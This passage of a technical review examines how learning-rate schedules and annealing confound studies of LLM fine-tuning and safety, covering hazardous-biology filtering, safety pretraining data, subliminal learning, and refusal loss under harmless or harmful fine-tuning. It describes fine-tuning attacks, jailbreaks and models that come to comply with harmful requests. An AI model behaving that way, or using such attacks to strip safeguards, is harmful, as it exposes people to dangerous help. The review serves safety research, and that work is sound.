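$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} - \operatorname{mean}(s_{\text{wrong}})}{\operatorname{sd}(s_{\text{wrong}})}$$

When $\rho$ is large, random changes to the scores are less likely to raise a wrong token's score above the correct one's. In the pretrained language models, Muon had the larger $\rho$ at small data budgets and AdamW had the larger $\rho$ at large ones, which matches the fine-tuning results.

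Li and colleagues also analysed a single matrix that stores pairs of facts. They proved that after one update, this ratio for plain gradient descent rises relative to Muon's as the number of facts per dimension grows, approaching $3\pi/8$ (about 1.18) times Muon's. Nobody uses plain gradient descent for language models, and the proof covers only one step, although simulations of many steps showed the same trend. The measurements on real models are better evidence, but they show only that the ratio and the forgetting change together.

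If the trend continued, a crossover at 10 tokens per parameter would make AdamW the better choice for almost every large model that developers intend to fine-tune. That is a long extrapolation from 600 million parameters. The runs also used only supervised fine-tuning, and developers of large models often continue with reinforcement learning. For now, readers should not assume that speedups measured in pretraining loss also mean reaching a better fine-tuned model faster.

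### When fine-tuning reorders checkpoints

Fine-tuning can also change the ranking of checkpoints from a single run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers lightly fine-tuned 23 of the model's checkpoints and compared their rankings before and after, separately for the 13 from the first stage of training and the 10 from later stages.

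In the first group, the checkpoint at step 159,000 ranked first before fine-tuning and third afterwards, while the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

| Step | Score before fine-tuning | Rank | Score after fine-tuning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 1 | 66.22 | 3 |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 6 | 66.83 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 in the first group and 0.44 in the second. The developers didn't repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, so a difference of 0.6 points may be due to chance. The scores before and after fine-tuning also come from different benchmarks, which could change the checkpoints' ranking even if fine-tuning did not.

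The full list of results is more convincing than the single swap. After fine-tuning, the checkpoints rank almost exactly in the order of their training steps, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 in both groups. Between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the scores before fine-tuning fluctuated around 65, while the scores after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The model was apparently still improving, but the base benchmarks did not show it. This may be because fine-tuning removes noise as a cooldown does, if its learning rate falls at the end, or because the base benchmarks test other abilities.

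### Overtraining and its confounded checkpoints

Springer and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which further pretraining improved the base model but made the fine-tuned one worse. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*. In their best-known example, OLMo-1B, they fine-tuned checkpoints from 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens on a set of conversations. The later checkpoint then scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval and about 2 per cent lower on general benchmarks.

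Both checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in data. The researchers acknowledge this confound, which probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction from usual. If annealing makes a model harder to fine-tune, the earlier checkpoint has an advantage, and the later one could do worse even if the additional 0.7 trillion tokens did no harm. The experiments on OLMo-2-7B and Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, also used intermediate checkpoints. Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in the OLMo 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens, but the same confound weakens that result.

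Their small-scale experiments don't have this problem, because each model had its own cosine schedule that reached zero at the end of its token budget. They trained separate models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on budgets from 4 to 128 billion tokens. The same amount of random noise in the parameters did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

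| Experiment | Checkpoints compared | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Intermediate checkpoints of one run | A decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens, from more data, a lower learning rate or both |
| OLMo-2-7B and Amber | Intermediate checkpoints of one run each | No firm conclusion about overtraining in either direction |
| 15 to 90 million parameters | Annealed endpoints at every budget | Longer training makes small models more fragile |

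A lower learning rate during fine-tuning protects a fragile model but also limits what it learns, so Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for each pretraining budget to get the best result on the new task. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned 30-million-parameter model's loss on general web text eventually rose for four of the six tasks shown, and its loss on the task itself eventually rose for two.

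The largest of these budgets gives the 30-million-parameter model more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B had reached about 3,000 by the end of its run, so a real effect in that model is plausible, but nobody can tell from these checkpoints how large it is. Annealing a branch from each checkpoint in the same way before fine-tuning would largely settle the question.

Yano and colleagues' results provide some further evidence for the account of overtraining, though their paper doesn't discuss them in these terms. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and on 2 trillion in separate runs, so the comparison doesn't depend on intermediate checkpoints. On all seven schedules, the longer runs had higher average benchmark scores before fine-tuning but lower scores on both MMLU and TruthfulQA afterward. With WSD and decay to zero, for instance, MMLU after fine-tuning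 was 36.7 for the shorter run and 33.7 for the longer one. However, the longer runs also used batches four times as large at the same peak learning rate, which reduces gradient noise and might itself lead to sharper regions.

### Where to measure

Models should be compared at the point where they will be used, which for a chat model is after all of its fine-tuning. A developer who releases a base model for others to adapt doesn't know what they will do with it, so the frontier over several fine-tuning datasets is more informative than any single score. The annealed pretraining endpoint is still the right place to measure when studying pretraining loss itself, as in a scaling law, or when users will run the base model without further training.

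Schedule state still matters when models are compared after fine-tuning. If one arm starts fine-tuning from an intermediate checkpoint and the other from a finished run, the mismatch carries over into the fine-tuned models, as may have happened with OLMo-1B. By default, each stage in each arm should therefore have its own schedule, planned for the length of that stage and annealed at its end. The results of Yano and colleagues and of Watts and colleagues are a reason to tune the length of the pretraining cooldown, including the option of no cooldown. That length should be chosen by the score after the last stage, and the last stage must end annealed.

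The fine-tuning learning rate needs to be tuned separately in each arm, for the same reason that the pretraining rate does. At 1 billion parameters, the constant-rate model of Yano and colleagues did best with a fine-tuning rate of 0.0003 and all six decayed models did best with 0.0001, so a single shared rate would have put one side at a disadvantage. This tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. Watts and colleagues limited each fine-tuning run to 10 million tokens, and fifty such runs would add about 0.3 per cent to the 192 billion tokens of their longest pretraining runs.

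## Safety measures applied during pretraining

Filters and added safety documents change the training data, and the value of training data can depend on the learning rate when the model sees it. The main studies of safety measures in pretraining compare finished models, so they avoid the simplest form of the error. How much their results depend on when in the schedule the safety measure was applied is less clear. Claims based on several checkpoints of one run are weaker, because the learning rate falls as the model reads more text. None of these studies measured how annealing affects a safety result, so any such effect can only be inferred from experiments on loss and general benchmarks.

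### Filtering hazardous biology from both stages

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about hazardous biology from the training data prevents a model from learning it. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, mostly names of viruses, cells and laboratory techniques. The weak filter sent those documents to a classifier and discarded only the ones it flagged. From the 50-billion-token mixture, the strong filter removed 9.4 per cent of documents and the weak filter removed 5.0 per cent.

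In the first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the learning rate followed a cosine from 0.0003 down to 4 per cent of that value. They call the second stage annealing, though the learning rate went back up before following another cosine to zero. Every arm took the same number of steps in each stage. Filtering left less text, so the filtered arms repeated a little of it to complete their schedules. Since every arm finished annealing with the same token budget, unfinished annealing can't explain the differences between them.

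The table gives accuracy on two versions of WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. In the first version the model sees four possible answers, and in the second the researchers score each answer separately. Random guessing would get 25 per cent on either version. The last column averages four general benchmarks.

| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General benchmarks |
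|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering lowered the average score on the two tests by about nine points. The averages of the four filtered arms are within 1.1 points of each other. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions, so chance alone gives each score on it an uncertainty of about 1.6 points. The strength of the filter therefore made no clear difference to hazardous knowledge in either stage, although the strong filter in the second stage seems to have lowered scores on the general benchmarks by a point or two.

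These arms can't show which stage produced the nine-point drop, because none of them filters only one stage. The last 50 billion tokens may have contributed far more to the drop than their share of the text would suggest. Academic papers made up 23 per cent of those tokens, and the researchers had chosen the mixture partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score.

An ability can change quickly in the final stage of training. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a small open model's average mathematics score at the end of each stage. The score was 3.2 after 6 trillion tokens and 7.3 after 10 trillion. It rose to 22.1 over the last trillion, while the learning rate fell to zero and the developers added their best mathematical text. The data and the learning rate changed together, so these scores don't show how much each contributed. Whether hazardous knowledge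 rises in the same way is untested.

Two more experimental arms would fill the gap, and they could start from the filtered and unfiltered checkpoints that O'Brien and colleagues released from the end of the first stage. One arm would take the unfiltered checkpoint through a filtered second stage, and the other would take a filtered checkpoint through an unfiltered second stage. The researchers estimate that a full run takes about 15,600 GPU-hours, so each of these branches would need roughly 1,400.

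The branches should also go through the fine-tuning attacks in the original study. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. A model trained on the hazardous text in the first stage might score poorly after a filtered second stage but still relearn the material quickly. This suspicion is also untested. How to measure such resistance belongs in the discussion of tamper resistance.

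The researchers also had a language model rewrite papers on hazardous biology to include errors, then mixed the false papers into the second stage of training for two strongly filtered arms. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the hazardous-biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A low learning rate is unlikely to explain the lack of clear improvement, because the rate restarted from its peak and the second stage received about 9 per cent of the run's summed learning rate, the same as its share of the tokens.

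### When to introduce safety data

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied these tendencies using data from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which rewrote harmful web pages instead of deleting them. Some rewrites are conversations in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is harmful. The most harmful pages became requests paired with refusals. In some experiments, harmful passages also carried a special marker, so that a decoding method called SafeBeam can drop any continuation after which the model assigns the marker a high probability.

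Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. In three arms, they started with text filtered to remove harmful content and added safety data after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training. In a fourth arm, they used only the filtered text.

They took their learning-rate schedule from SmolLM2. According to Ben Allal and colleagues, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model used WSD, with a linear decay to zero over the last 10 per cent of training. Scaled to 600 billion tokens, the decay covers the last 60 billion. The SmolLM2 developers used a different schedule, cosine, for their comparisons of web datasets. Either schedule would give all four arms matching endpoints, but the two weight late data very differently, as the following calculation shows. It omits warmup and assumes that the cosine schedule decays to zero.

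| Safety data starts at | Tokens from then on | Part of these in the WSD cooldown | Share of summed learning rate, WSD | Share of summed learning rate, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 12.5% | 79% | 61% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 25% | 37% | 10% |
| Never | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |

With a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the safety phase's weight in training stays close to its share of the tokens. A cosine schedule would have made the steps on safety data much smaller in the run that introduced this data 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, so a poor result could have been due to the schedule rather than the late start.

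With ordinary sampling, the models whose safety measures started 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining were the least likely to continue a harmful prompt, and the safe-only model was the most likely. The late-start models also did best after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model that started at 20 per cent was the safest. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was generally best, presumably because the model had more practice linking the marker to harmful text. But SafeBeam worked better with the later starts against an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request.

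The learning rate is unlikely to explain the differences between the three arms with safety data, because all three were trained on the same kind of mixture throughout the cooldown. It could explain part of their lead over the safe-only arm, which had no safety data in the cooldown or before it. One could test this by annealing the safe-only model from 540 billion tokens on the mixture with safety data. If the result were about as safe as the model whose safety data started at 60 per cent of training, most of the benefit would come from the last tenth of training. This test would take a tenth of the compute of a full run.

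The amount of safety data is a more serious confound. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing also matters, because models trained on more safety data were not consistently safer. That doesn't follow, since a moderate amount might work better than a small or large one regardless of timing. An arm that used safety data from the start, at 40 per cent of the usual density, would get the same total as the arm that started 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. Comparing the two would separate timing from amount.

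The models also differed in general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model given safety data from the start scored 12.7 per cent, the model given it from the 60 per cent mark scored 5.8, and the safe-only model scored 6.0. Weaker general knowledge may change how a model responds to harmful prompts, regardless of its safety training. The reported error bars also seem to cover only repeated sampling from the same models, so small differences between start times could come from chance variation between pretraining runs.

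### Adding safety judgements to the text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that even perfectly safe training data is not enough to make a model safe, because the model can infer harmful answers from harmless facts. They demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where explaining that a drug causes heart failure is acceptable but telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure is not. They trained small models on different versions of the data and tried to extract the forbidden answers, either by starting the model's reply for it or by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

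| Training data | Forbidden answers after a started reply | Forbidden answers after fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Forbidden statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mention of harmful effects removed | Near 0 | Near 0 | 53.9% |
| Forbidden statements removed, safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

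The method in the last row inserts a short judgement after every passage, stating whether the passage is safe and, if not, what kind of harm it involves. If the passage is judged unsafe, a signal to stop follows. The fine-tuning data contains the same judgements, so the finished model checks its answer as it writes. All the versions used the same training settings. The gaps between them are large and seem unlikely to come from annealing helping some versions more than others, although nobody has measured whether it did.

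For a more realistic test, Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, using WSD with the decay in the final 20 per cent. One arm had the judgements in both pretraining and post-training, one had them only in post-training, and a baseline had none. All three used the same pretraining schedule, so schedule mismatch is not a concern when comparing them. It could be a concern in the comparison with SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, because another group trained that model on different data.

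Adding the judgements to pretraining raised the share of unsafe responses that the model detected from 80.4 to 91.2 per cent. Of the responses it flagged as unsafe, the share that were unsafe fell slightly, from 97.8 to 94.9 per cent. When fine-tuned on harmful examples, a model trained on the judgements only in post-training soon lost the behaviour, while the model trained on them in both stages mostly kept it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that adding synthetic documents about alignment to an ordinary pretraining mixture complements post-training.

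The robustness to fine-tuning depends on help from the company that hosts the model. In the main tests, the researchers mixed about 30 safety examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a judgement. Without these measures, the success rate of the harmful fine-tuning attack rose from 7.0 to 79.5 per cent. Even harmless fine-tuning raised it from 0 to 20.8 per cent. The method therefore offers little protection for a model whose weights are public.

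The comparison with post-training alone shows that the judgements in pretraining helped, but the arm with judgements in both stages also had far more practice. The comparison doesn't show whether the practice has to run through all of pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that a later portion might be enough for larger models. One test would take the baseline's checkpoint at 80 billion tokens and add the judgements only during the cooldown, using a fifth of the compute of a full run. A second branch could introduce them somewhat earlier, since in the experiments on data order, new material often worked better if the learning rate was still high when it arrived. Neither prediction has been tested for safety data.

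The fine-tuning learning rate may also have affected the size of the benefit. Every arm used 0.0005, the same as the peak rate in pretraining, whereas most of the annealed models in the study by Yano and colleagues did best with a fine-tuning rate below their pretraining rate. A high rate could have overwritten some of what the models learned in pretraining and so made the benefit look smaller. Tuning the rate separately for each arm would test this.

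### Claims based on checkpoints of one run

Some researchers test several checkpoints from a single pretraining run to study how a safety-related property develops. The table shows how closely the amount of training text and the learning rate can be linked, assuming each run followed one cosine schedule from the peak rate down to a tenth of it.

| Checkpoint | Share of training completed | Learning rate, share of peak |
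|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, step 85,000 | 59% | 42% |
| Pythia-160M, step 115,000 | 80% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, step 125,000 | 87% | 13% |
| Pythia-160M, step 143,000 | 100% | 10% |
| TinyLlama, 2.0 trillion tokens | 67% | 33% |
| TinyLlama, 2.5 trillion tokens | 83% | 16% |
| TinyLlama, 3.0 trillion tokens | 100% | 10% |

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used the Pythia checkpoints to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal. When teacher and student started from the same checkpoint, the effect was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply.

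The falling learning rate might have contributed to this rise, but two of the study's other findings count against it as the main cause. The rise came at different times in Pythia models of the same size, which presumably shared a learning rate schedule. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled numbers, preferences already transferred by step 4,000, when the learning rate would have been close to its peak. The second finding is weaker evidence because those experiments also prepared the teachers differently.

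Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different checkpoints and found that the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one. The checkpoint at step 85,000, for instance, was a better teacher than student. Annealing a copy of that checkpoint would help explain why. If the copy learned preferences about as well as the final model, the original's high learning rate would be the cause of its weakness as a student. If the copy remained a poor student, the cause would more likely be that the checkpoint had trained on less text than the final model.

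The researchers also tested what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences. For a preference for dogs, these replacements produced nearly the full effect at steps 115,000 and 125,000, but only 62 per cent of it at the end of training. This drop may not be enough to conclude that the signal moves from number frequencies to the order of the numbers late in pretraining.

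Under the assumed schedule, the learning rate hardly changes between step 125,000 and the end, so annealing is not an obvious explanation for the drop. Ordinary variation is at least as plausible, since the replacements retained from 40 to 92 per cent of the effect across four preferences and three versions of the final model. Because the retained share depended mainly on the teacher, one could test the learning rate's role by annealing only the teachers from steps 115,000 and 125,000 and repeating the test. If the replacements still retained nearly all of the effect, that would rule out the learning rate but not chance.

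The confound is more serious for a claim by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024). In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that language models are *elastic*, meaning that after safety training they tend to spring back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They also argue that this tendency grows with the amount of pretraining data. To test this, they fine-tuned each of the three TinyLlama checkpoints in the table on up to 10,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned the resulting models on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The later the checkpoint, the faster its safety score fell at first. The same happened when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

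Between the first and last of these checkpoints, the amount of training text grew by half, while the learning rate would have fallen by about two thirds. Since annealing can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning, the later checkpoints could have lost their safety training faster even if the additional text had no effect. Springer and colleagues' comparison of OLMo-1B checkpoints has the same weakness. No one has tested this possibility for TinyLlama, and the theory in the paper can't settle the question because it treats a model as a compressed version of its pooled training data and includes no learning rate.

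Cooldown branches would separate the two explanations. Researchers could anneal the checkpoints at 2.0 and 2.5 trillion tokens to the final learning rate, using perhaps 50 billion tokens each, then repeat the safe and unsafe fine-tuning. If the later checkpoints still lost their safety faster, the evidence for an effect of pretraining data would be much stronger. If the three curves nearly coincided, the learning rate schedule would explain most of the original trend. Neither result would affect the rest of the case for elasticity, since the experiments on model size and on other model families don't use intermediate pretraining checkpoints.

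## Safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions or school mathematics, and the resulting models tend to refuse fewer harmful requests. Several studies show that the size of this drop depends on the learning rate and other optimization settings. They provide only indirect evidence about stopping before the learning rate has decayed, because they don't isolate its effect.

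### How much better settings help

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, and the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent.

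Those runs used the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples. With the same data, higher rates and smaller batches generally raised the harmful share on Alpaca further. Smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. With batches of 16 and a rate of 0.00005, the sum of the learning rates over all steps is 20 times that under the recommended settings, assuming the same schedule shape.

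In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (COLM 2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues tested how far better training settings could reduce the loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and Orca, another instruction collection, and measured the share of adversarial prompts that drew harmful responses. Choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps well lowered that share from 16 to about 5 per cent while maintaining task performance. Averaging the weights during fine-tuning preserved safety further, and the two together did better than existing methods that require extra safety data.

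If the original models gave almost no harmful responses, better settings removed about two thirds of the safety loss in this case. The measure was keyword matching, which typically looks for stock refusal phrases and can misjudge a reply that refuses in other words. The headline figure also combines the effects of three settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Lower learning rates at equal task performance

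A low enough learning rate always preserves safety, because a rate of zero leaves the model unchanged. A useful comparison of learning rates therefore also has to measure what the model learned. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare learning rates only on safety. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that their method rated riskiest. The model complied with 71 per cent of harmful requests after training at a learning rate of 0.00005 and with 14 per cent at 0.00001, but it may also have learned less from the data at the lower rate.

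In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, tool use and legal questions. They measured the gain on each task and the change in nine abilities the model already had, including resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful prompts. On science, the settings chosen by task score alone raised that score by 36.8 points and lowered the average of the nine abilities by 8.5. Settings chosen to balance the two raised the science score by 34.6 points and lowered the average by only 1.4. Most of the losses came from tests in which the model writes its own answer, including both safety tests.

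The effect of batch size seems to depend on the learning rate, so a recommendation to use large batches would be too simple. Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches made safety worse at their higher learning rate. Joshi and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, smaller batches generally matched or improved on the task gain of larger ones without more forgetting.

Lower learning rates don't always help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes short runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples. After one epoch, the model's instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2 to 54.3 at the higher rate and to 40.5 at a rate five times lower. A second epoch at the lower rate hardly changed the score. Because this was a base model learning to reason at length, the lower rate may have left it partway through learning a new way of answering. The result is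 still a reason to test several rates instead of assuming that the lowest is safest.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained small models on a larger model's responses, hoping to make them resist jailbreaks. The jailbreak success rate for Gemma-2-2B instead rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent, and no learning rate in the tested range improved safety overall. This case differs from ordinary fine-tuning because the data was meant to change safety behaviour.

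Even a short fine-tuning run can make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of the harmful test requests complied with more than half after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. This happened even when the researchers picked examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training. For one model, this selection lowered the share of harmful requests it complied with from 83 to 54 per cent.

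Similar measures also reduce the broad misalignment that models can develop after training on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value removed 76.5 per cent of this misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Insecure code isn't harmless data, so this result supports the general pattern but doesn't measure the safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning.

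### Variation between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much the measured safety loss varies when the settings stay the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized sets of Dolly and Alpaca examples, using five random seeds and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 100. Another 50 checkpoints came from Llama models trained on answers that Llama itself had written. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64. The researchers then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled.

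With ordinary answers, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, one seed gave 73 per cent and another 82 per cent. A range of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four. With that much variation, a difference between two arms would have to be about 11 points to be convincing with one run per arm, or about five points with five. Most other cases varied less.

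The training data also affected how much safety was lost. When Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, it fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than when it trained on the original answers. After one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The optimization settings were the same for both sets of answers, so they can't fully explain the loss.

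The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the plain pretrained versions. If the researchers used those versions, part of the increase may have come from the models learning to answer requests at all, rather than from a loss of refusals.

The study also has an unannealed-checkpoint problem on a small scale. The checkpoints from the first four epochs come from runs planned for five. If the learning rate fell linearly to zero, it was at 80 per cent of its peak after the first epoch and 20 per cent after the fourth. The share of fulfilled requests rose or stayed level as training continued, but under that schedule the trend would combine the effects of more training and a lower learning rate. Separate runs planned for one, two and three epochs would distinguish the two effects.

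### Why weight averaging might preserve refusals

Kim and colleagues used an exponential moving average. In its usual form, the software keeps a second copy of the weights, $\phi$, and after each step moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\phi_t = \beta\phi_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\theta_t, \qquad \phi_0 = \theta_0$$

If $u_i$ is the change in the weights at step $i$, the average after $T$ steps is

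$$\phi_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(1-\beta^{\,T-i+1}\right)u_i$$

In an exponential moving average of the weights with decay $\beta$, the last update counts for only $1-\beta$ of its full size, while much older updates count almost fully. This weighting resembles a falling learning rate, just as averaging checkpoints does in pretraining. If noise in the weights disrupts refusals, averaging could restore refusals by removing that noise.

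The same formula allows a simpler explanation. In a short run, even the first updates count for less than their full size, so the average stays close to the original model, whose refusals were intact. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.99 and the weights drift steadily in one direction. After 1,000 steps the averaged model has covered 90 per cent of the distance, but after 100 steps it has covered only 37 per cent. (If training instead continues from the averaged weights at every step, plain gradient descent takes steps $1-\beta$ times as long, which is the same as lowering the learning rate.)

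Kim and colleagues credit both a more stable training path and closeness to the original model. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) likewise describes the average as less noisy than ordinary fine-tuning but slower to progress.

Measurements of how far the weights move give mixed support to the second explanation. Wang and colleagues found that as Qwen3-8B moved towards a version trained on unsafe answers, its safety fell only moderately at first and then collapsed, as if the model could move some distance before its refusals failed. But Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in total weight movement between runs that forgot badly and runs that didn't. If closeness matters, the direction of movement probably matters more than the distance.

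One fine-tuning run at a constant learning rate could supply most of an experiment to separate the explanations. Researchers would compare its final weights with three alternatives:

| Model | Less noise | Closer to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average of the run | Yes | Yes, especially in a short run |
| Short cooldown from the final weights | Yes | Not by design |
| Point on the line between original and final weights | Partly | Yes |

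They would choose the averaging strength and the point on the line so that all the models had about the same task score. Noise would be the likelier cause if the cooldown restored refusals as much as averaging did. If only averaging and moving along the line helped, the likelier cause would be closeness. Block and Zhang's corrected average would be a useful fourth alternative because it is designed to remove the lag while still reducing noise.

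### What a defence has to beat

Many proposed defences aim to preserve refusals by changing how the model is fine-tuned. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), for example, tests methods for preventing forgetting against standard fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. The apparent benefit of any such defence depends on how well the researchers tuned the standard baseline. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a defence that reduced harmful responses from 16 to 6 per cent would look very effective, but better training settings alone would have reduced them slightly further.

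Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning after tuning both well, although the method is meant to prevent forgetting in general, not safety loss in particular. In self-distillation fine-tuning, the model trains on its own responses, and its teacher is a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. Earlier work had found that this caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. In the table, "balanced" means that the researchers chose the settings with the highest task gain minus average loss on the nine earlier abilities. All figures are in percentage points.

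| Task | Method | Gain and loss, chosen by task score | Gain and loss, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Ordinary | 36.8 and 8.5 | 34.6 and 1.4 |
| Science | Self-distillation | 38.3 and 6.4 | 37.0 and 3.2 |
| Tool use | Ordinary | 28.5 and 2.7 | 28.5 and 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 and 2.1 | 28.5 and 2.1 |
| Law | Ordinary | 23.3 and 9.9 | 23.3 and 9.9 |
| Law | Self-distillation | 26.8 and 8.5 | 26.7 and 5.4 |

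With balanced settings, ordinary fine-tuning was competitive with self-distillation on science and tool use. On law, self-distillation still learned more and forgot less, so poor tuning of the baseline doesn't fully explain its advantage there.

A comparison of defences should report refusals separately. If refusals are one of nine abilities in an average, a nine-point fall in refusals alone would lower the average by only one point. Researchers also need to compare methods at equal task scores, or plot safety against task score for each method, because a defence that slows learning will otherwise look safe. Tuning the baseline needn't involve testing many settings. Joshi and colleagues used a simple search that tested four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best balance on science and tool use, but fell 2.7 points short on law.

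Some rankings do hold across learning rates. In *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of safety methods for image generators, the methods kept the same order at fine-tuning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, though all became less robust at higher rates. This is good evidence that the choice of rate didn't create the differences between those methods. It doesn't show how each would compare with well-tuned fine-tuning without a defence.

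### Whether unfinished decay matters

The learning rate can affect forgetting even when it stays constant throughout training. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters at constant rates to rule out the schedule as a cause. At the same training loss, models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. The study did not measure refusals, but it shows why a benefit from a lower peak rate is not evidence of a benefit from annealing.

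They also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining. For SmolLM3, forgetting rose sharply in checkpoints taken after the pretraining learning rate began to fall. This agrees with the earlier evidence that annealing can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. Annealing might also make refusals easier to lose.

Removing the learning-rate decay from both arms is an easy check, already used in a related field. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports that the gap between locked and ordinary models remained when fine-tuning used a constant learning rate.

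The cooldown in the averaging experiment would directly test how annealing affects refusals if researchers added a control that trained for the same number of extra steps without lowering the learning rate. Annealing might restore refusals that noise had disrupted, or it might fit the model more closely to the harmless data and weaken refusals further.

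## Unlearning, tamper resistance and adversarial training

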